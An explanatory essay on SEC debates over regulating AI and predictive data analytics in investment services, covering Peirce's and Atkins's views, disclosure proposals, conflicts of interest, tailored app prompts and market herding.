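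In her speech *Artificial Fears and Human Intelligence*, given at an SEC roundtable in March 2025, Peirce said that the agency had given in to sensationalism when it tried to regulate predictive data analytics "broadly and clumsily". She accepted that AI could pose real risks to investors and that the SEC might have a role in addressing them, but said it should first understand the particular problem and why a rule was the right solution. She compared regulating AI with regulating people, who she said are more complex and also cause trouble, and warned against letting the worst cases of misuse define the rules.

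Peirce's advice to define the problem before acting is sensible, but its value depends largely on how precisely the SEC must define it. The 2023 release described software that steers investors toward choices that earn the firm money, and it cited an earlier enforcement case. Peirce's real objection was that the remedy went so far beyond this problem. Her test would be more useful if she had said what evidence would justify a rule.

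### AI in company reports

The next dispute was about what public companies should tell their shareholders about AI. In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee considered a draft recommendation with three parts, listed in PLI's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee to Discuss Recommendations for AI Disclosure* (2025). Companies would adopt a definition of AI, disclose how their boards oversee it, if they do, and report how they use it, including its effects on their operations and customers only if those were material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. According to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the committee's reason was that existing disclosures were too inconsistent for investors to compare.

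In *Iceboxes And Soapboxes*, Peirce (2025) doubted that inconsistency among companies' AI disclosures was a problem. She argued that a newly public company with a handful of employees uses AI differently from a global company with thousands, so their reports should differ. She thought a prescriptive rule would have companies fill in the blanks of a script written by the SEC. A question about board oversight might also push them to set up an AI committee they did not need, and she did not think disclosure rules should shape how companies are run. She added that the SEC has no authority to demand immaterial information unless Congress directs otherwise, and asked why only the third part of the draft mentioned materiality.

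She also objected to an official definition of AI, and asked why the SEC should not leave that to the companies using the technology. She was responding to a passage in which earlier panelists had asked the SEC for guidance on what counts as AI, but the committee's position was closer to hers than it appeared, because in the draft it told each company to adopt a definition. The committee may have conceded too much. If every company chooses its own definition, investors will still struggle to compare companies, which was the committee's original complaint.

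The draft was also less prescriptive than new AI rules would have been. It would have added guidance to existing disclosure requirements, which the drafters considered flexible enough, according to an excerpt in TheCorporateCounsel.net's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee* (2025). The committee approved the recommendation "with some dissent", according to Free Writings' *Investor Advisory Committee*. Atkins was no more enthusiastic about it than Peirce. Nelson Mullins' *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance* reported his view that investors could rely on the current principles-based rules.

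Peirce's position here is consistent with her 2023 dissent, but it weakens the dissent's argument that investors can be trusted to think for themselves. They can do so only if they get information they can use, and companies may describe AI in ways that make a serious investment hard to tell from a fashionable label. The materiality test catches important omissions but does less to make companies' accounts comparable.

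### Responsibility for AI agents

By March 2026, firms were using AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. At a SIFMA seminar, Peirce again criticized rule-making that took a "suspicious view" of new technology, and said that AI could help firms detect wrongdoing and help the SEC examine more firms. But she said that firms remain responsible for what their AI agents do, according to Katten.

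In the simplest application of Peirce's argument to AI, a firm that would be liable for an employee's misleading advice is also liable when a program gives that advice, and the SEC needs no definition of AI to hold it responsible. It is harder to say how carefully a firm must check an AI agent before letting it deal with customers. A firm that takes the responsibility seriously will probably test the agent, record the results and test again when the agent changes, much as the SEC proposed in 2023. Peirce would have left the firm to work out how much of this was enough.

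## Do AI's conflicts of interest and scale call for special rules?

Peirce wanted the SEC to identify a particular problem with AI before writing rules about it. Supporters of the 2023 proposal thought they had already identified one. They argued that one biased model can reach a huge number of clients at once, that software can tailor prompts to each person in ways a warning does little to counter, and that even the firm using a model can miss a conflict of interest built into it. A separate worry is that many firms will rely on similar models and end up buying or selling at the same time.

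Gensler argued for new rules in the SEC's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023). If a firm sets its app to choose prompts partly to raise the firm's revenue, the conflict is built into the app's calculations and repeated with every customer. Like Peirce, Gensler said that a firm's obligations should hold whatever technology it uses, but he thought the new rules were needed to ensure that they did.

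### One model, a million clients

The SEC described an algorithm that comes to favor investments more profitable for the firm. The firm might then send the same tainted advice through its chatbot, its phone notifications and its robo-adviser, a service that gives automated investment advice. The SEC cited a law review article by Sophia Duffy and Steve Parrish, who wrote that a robo-adviser's conflicts are arguably worse than a human adviser's because they can affect many more clients.

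In a hypothetical case, a model steers one million clients, with $10,000 each, into a fund that costs 0.4 percentage points a year more than an equally good one. Each client loses $40 a year, and together they lose $40 million. A human adviser who gives the same advice to 200 such clients costs them $8,000 a year. The legal requirements depend on who gives the advice and how.

| How clients reach the costlier fund | Existing duties | What the proposal would have added |
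|---|---|---|
| An adviser's model chooses it | Fiduciary duty, under which clients can accept some conflicts after full disclosure | Testing, records, and removal of any bias that put the firm first |
| A broker's app recommends it | Regulation Best Interest, which requires policies for finding and handling conflicts | The same |
| A broker's app promotes it without recommending it | Fraud law and industry rules, but not Regulation Best Interest | The same |
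| A human adviser recommends it without software | Fiduciary duty | Nothing |

In her dissent, Peirce pointed out that other technologies had also helped firms expand quickly, and asked why the SEC was singling out the ones covered by its proposal. This was a good question, because a firm could also recommend the costlier fund to a million people in an email newsletter, or pay 5,000 human advisers a bonus for selling it. Clients would lose the same $40 million either way, and the proposal might add no protection.

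The SEC's enforcement record supports her. Seventy-nine investment advisers agreed in 2019 to return more than $125 million to clients. They had put clients into versions of mutual funds that charged an extra fee, without adequately disclosing that cheaper versions of the same funds were available. This is almost exactly the conflict in the example, and it arose without AI. The SEC also cited its 2022 settlement with Charles Schwab, though this case involved a robo-adviser. The SEC found that Schwab had misled clients about why the service kept part of their money in cash, which earned income for Schwab. The company agreed to pay $187 million.

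So existing law can reach large conflicts, including automated ones, but mostly after the damage is done and somebody has noticed it. The 79 advisers had reported themselves, so their case is weak evidence of how many the SEC would have found on its own. A client who loses $40 a year will probably never notice, and has little reason to sue. If the firm in the example keeps the whole $40 million and sees a one-in-four chance that the SEC will catch it, the scheme is worth it financially unless the firm expects to hand over more than $160 million if caught.

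This is a reasonable argument for making firms check advice before they give it to very large numbers of people, but it applies equally to the 5,000 human advisers. A rule based on the number of clients affected would deal with scale directly and treat people and software the same.

### Prompts tailored to each customer

Unlike a newsletter, a trading app can send each user a different message. Gensler illustrated this with an example from his childhood. His mother dressed him in green and his identical twin in red, and he thought he might now respond less well to green prompts. An app could detect such a preference by trying different colors and recording what he did next, without any information about his childhood. Gensler asked whether the firm would then avoid green to help him invest well or to increase its own revenue.

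The older technologies are a weaker comparison here. An examiner can read a newsletter once and know what every customer saw. If an app shows a million customers different prompts at different times, the examiner needs the firm's data and a way to analyze it. Firms could reach many customers long before AI, but they needed a large sales force to give each one individual attention.

Tailoring also makes disclosure harder. In passages Peirce quoted in her dissent, the SEC argued that a single warning at the start of the relationship would be too long or too vague, because the conflicts could differ between investors and change as the software learned. It added that some apps encourage habits and are constantly present. Peirce asked how far this reasoning would extend and what other areas of regulation would have to change.

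Her question deserved a clearer answer than the SEC gave, but there is a workable limit. Disclosure works best when the firm can state the conflict in terms the customer can act on. "This fund will cost you $40 a year more, and we earn the difference" is short and useful. "We chose this color because you trade more when you see it" is also honest, but it is less clear what the customer should do about it, particularly if the color changes tomorrow. Even if disclosure is weak in the second case, it does not follow that investors are helpless in general.

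The SEC offered only thin evidence of how much harm such prompts do. It quoted responses to its 2021 request for comments on the features apps use to hold customers' attention. Pace University's Investor Rights Clinic wrote that live price alerts prompt people to check their portfolios, which can lead to extra trades that do not suit long-term saving. A professional game designer said trading apps had drawn him from value investing into day trading and speculation, until he gave them up. Another investor thought one app's design nudged people toward options, which are riskier than ordinary shares.

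These accounts make the mechanism plausible, but because they come from people who chose to write in, they do not show how common the problem is. Some of these people might have traded heavily with any broker. A better test would send alerts to a random half of a broker's customers and compare how often each half traded, what they paid and what they earned. Brokers are well placed to run this test, since SEC staff had observed that firms already analyze how well particular features influence retail investors. Without such results, nobody can say how much of the extra trading is due to the prompts, or how much is due to a conflict of interest rather than convenience.

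### The gap in Regulation Best Interest

Peirce replied that the SEC could already pursue bad actors. That argument is hardest to defend for prompts that fall short of a recommendation, because Regulation Best Interest does not cover them. The SEC noted that brokers often provide services without recommending anything.

Suppose a broker's app detects that a customer keeps looking at a particular share. It sends an alert that the price has fallen 5%, with a large button for placing an order. The broker earns money on each trade and has found that this customer trades most when alerts arrive late at night. The alert is true, so it would be hard to call fraud. It may not be a recommendation either, since it does not tell the customer to buy or sell. An adviser who did this to a client would have to justify it under a fiduciary duty, but a broker may not have an equivalent duty.

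The SEC acknowledged that rules on fraud, advertising and supervision still apply to the broker, and that FINRA has its own rules on particular conflicts. In 2004 the SEC used fraud law against Edward Jones, a broker that had promoted certain fund families without disclosing that they were paying it. That case depended on a hidden payment, so it would not help much against a broker that openly earns money from trading and designs its app to produce more trading.

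Peirce doubted that the SEC had the authority to close this gap. She asked whether it could apply the rule to brokers' interactions in general, and whether the proposal was a "backdoor attempt" to expand Regulation Best Interest. That is a fair description, since Gensler openly wanted to protect investors from prompts that "may not amount to providing advice or recommendations." Whether the SEC had the authority is harder to judge. It proposed the broker rule under a provision, added by Congress in 2010, that requires it to restrict sales practices and conflicts of interest it finds contrary to the public interest. The provision is not limited to recommendations, so the SEC had a respectable argument. No court ruled on the question, because the SEC dropped the proposal.

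A critic quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *SEC rule on data analytics praised by consumer groups, ripped by industry* predicted that the proposal would push firms from brokerage toward advisory services, although almost all small investors get their advice through brokers. That is an argument for a narrower rule, and the SEC had listed one among its alternatives. It would have applied the new duties only to brokers, and only when they used covered technology without making a recommendation, which would have avoided duplicating Regulation Best Interest. This alternative would still have been specific to technology, but it fits the gap in existing rules much better than the rule the SEC proposed.

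### When the firm cannot see the conflict

A firm can also have a conflict without intending one. Suppose its salespeople spent years pushing the firm's own funds, and it then trains a model on the record of what clients bought. The model may learn to recommend the funds that earn the firm the most, even if it was never given information about which those are. The SEC warned about such biased data and about models that drift toward more profitable recommendations after the firm starts using them. A model can also mistakenly favor an outside fund over a cheaper one of the firm's own. The SEC said its proposal would not treat that as a conflict, although the firm's ordinary duties would still apply.

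Peirce's point that people are even more complex than AI is a good reply to the claim that opacity alone justifies special treatment. Nobody can inspect an adviser's brain to see whether a bonus influenced a recommendation. Regulators look instead at how the firm pays its staff, what the staff told clients and which products they sold, and regulators can do the same when a program gives the advice.

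But a firm can test a program more easily than a person. It could run its model on 10,000 imaginary clients, remove one piece of information about the firm's revenue, and run it again on the same clients. If the share of clients steered into the firm's own fund fell from 60% to 35%, for example, the firm would learn that the revenue information had influenced the model's recommendations. It cannot repeat a human adviser's meetings with one motive removed. The SEC relied on this point when it argued that firms could use such comparisons, known as A/B tests, to measure and neutralize a conflict. So although complexity is a poor reason for stricter rules on AI, the ease of testing is a better reason to expect firms to test it.

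Existing duties already partly address AI's conflicts of interest. A broker that uses a model to make recommendations without looking for conflicts could break Regulation Best Interest even if it meant no harm. It is less clear whether a firm that made a sensible effort to find conflicts but missed one would also break the rule.

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee came close to a useful compromise. In a draft discussed in December 2023, it accepted that firms could not fully and fairly disclose how "deeply complex and opaque" algorithms work, and it did not propose disclosure as the remedy for those. But it thought disclosure might be enough for some simpler tools, and criticized the SEC for apparently assuming it never would be. The committee did not vote on that draft. The recommendation put to it on March 7, 2024 omitted this passage and noted that the SEC's proposal built on the existing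 standard that a firm must not put its own interest first.

Before the vote, Peirce asked in *Change* (2024) why the new draft was "toned down so considerably" and what had happened to its emphasis on disclosure. She said that members had apparently discussed the earlier draft with people outside the committee, and complained that half an hour was too short for a public debate on the new one. Her complaint was about procedure, but the substance also mattered because the deleted passage was more helpful than its replacement. The deleted passage also included a concession missing from her dissent, that some software is too complicated for disclosure to work.

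The committee's distinction could be made technology-neutral. A client cannot give informed consent to a conflict that the adviser cannot explain, so the adviser should have to remove it, whether it comes from a neural network or an elaborate pay scheme. That June, in *Prepared Remarks before the Investor Advisory Committee* (2024), Gensler said he had asked the staff to consider next steps after hearing from the public and the committee.

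### Many firms with similar models

Many firms acting together can be dangerous even without a conflict of interest. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten firms use similar models and bad news arrives. Each firm's model recommends that its clients sell a total of $50 million of the same share within an hour. If investors normally trade $200 million of that share in a day, the combined sales of $500 million could push the price down sharply, and the fall might lead the models to recommend more selling. This could happen even if each firm gave its own clients reasonable advice.

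The 2023 proposal would have done little about this. Its main duties would have applied only when a covered technology took the firm's own interest into account, so they would not have covered ten models that left that interest out. Fiduciary duty and Regulation Best Interest do not solve the problem either, because a firm owes those duties to its own customers. An adviser who told a client to keep a falling share for the sake of the wider market might even breach them.

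Trading programs might also learn to collude at other investors' expense. *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, a 2021 article by Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, explores that risk, but the SEC cited it only as background on how firms use machine learning. The proposal concerned how firms deal with their own investors, so it would have been an odd place to regulate collusion between trading systems.

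Even the SEC's current leadership takes part of this concern seriously. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (May 2026), Atkins warned that errors could spread "at an alarming speed" if firms across the industry adopt the same tools. He gave no example of this having happened. An error that many firms share is also somewhat easier to deal with than a sensible reaction they share, because each firm has its own reasons to find mistakes in its advice.

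Peirce's dissent did not discuss herding, but her point about earlier technologies applies well to it. In the stock market crash of October 1987, many large investors were following similar computer-guided strategies of selling as prices fell. Exchanges later introduced market-wide trading halts, which apply to every seller whatever software they use. Firms' use of similar AI models may make stronger safeguards necessary, but these are more likely to be rules for the whole market than duties attached to a particular kind of software.

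### SEC policy since the withdrawal

Atkins has kept most of Peirce's position. In *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets* (March 2026), he called the SEC's duty to protect investors "technology neutral" and said that misconduct remains misconduct in any medium. He said the agency would pursue both people who use AI to commit fraud and people who exaggerate what their AI can do.

The SEC is also using AI. It set up a task force in August 2025 to build tools that help staff choose firms to examine, detect possible misconduct and review disclosures. Atkins said an algorithm's finding could not be the only basis for an enforcement action. Better detection would strengthen Peirce's case for relying on existing law, because that approach's weakness is that small losses spread over many clients are easy to miss. Better detection would help less with prompts that existing law may not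 cover.

In the May remarks, Atkins accepted more of the critics' case than Peirce had. He placed AI in a long line of tools that includes the telegraph and the ticker tape, but said it operates at a unique scale. He also acknowledged that opaque models make it harder to understand how decisions are reached. He still held that firms are responsible for the results of their tools and for telling investors how they use them, and that the SEC would not dictate which models they choose. This approach keeps disclosure in the central role it would have lost under the 2023 proposal. Atkins did not say what should happen when a firm cannot explain its own model.

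The SEC returned to the subject at a public roundtable on November 9, 2026, five weeks after Peirce left. The topics were machine-understandable data, which is organized so that software can interpret it, and "super intelligence", which *SEC And AI* (Alois, 2026) explains is President Trump's new name for AI. One panel was scheduled to cover how the market uses the technology, and the other its risks and costs and what the SEC should consider to make it easier to use. The agency's chief economist, Joshua White, said beforehand that "high-quality information is critical," according to EconoTimes' *SEC to Weigh Data Use and Risks* (2026).

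Uyeda opened the event and Atkins closed it, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Roundtable on Machine-Understandable Data Closes With Remarks From Chairman Atkins* (2026). Bulusu (2026) reported in *SEC chair calls for industry collaboration on high-quality data standards* that Atkins called the technology an extraordinary opportunity to make markets more efficient, but cautioned that it depends entirely on the integrity of its inputs. Better data would prevent some of the mistakes the SEC worried about in 2023, such as recommendations based on mislabeled records, but a firm could still give a model accurate data and set it to maximize the firm's revenue.
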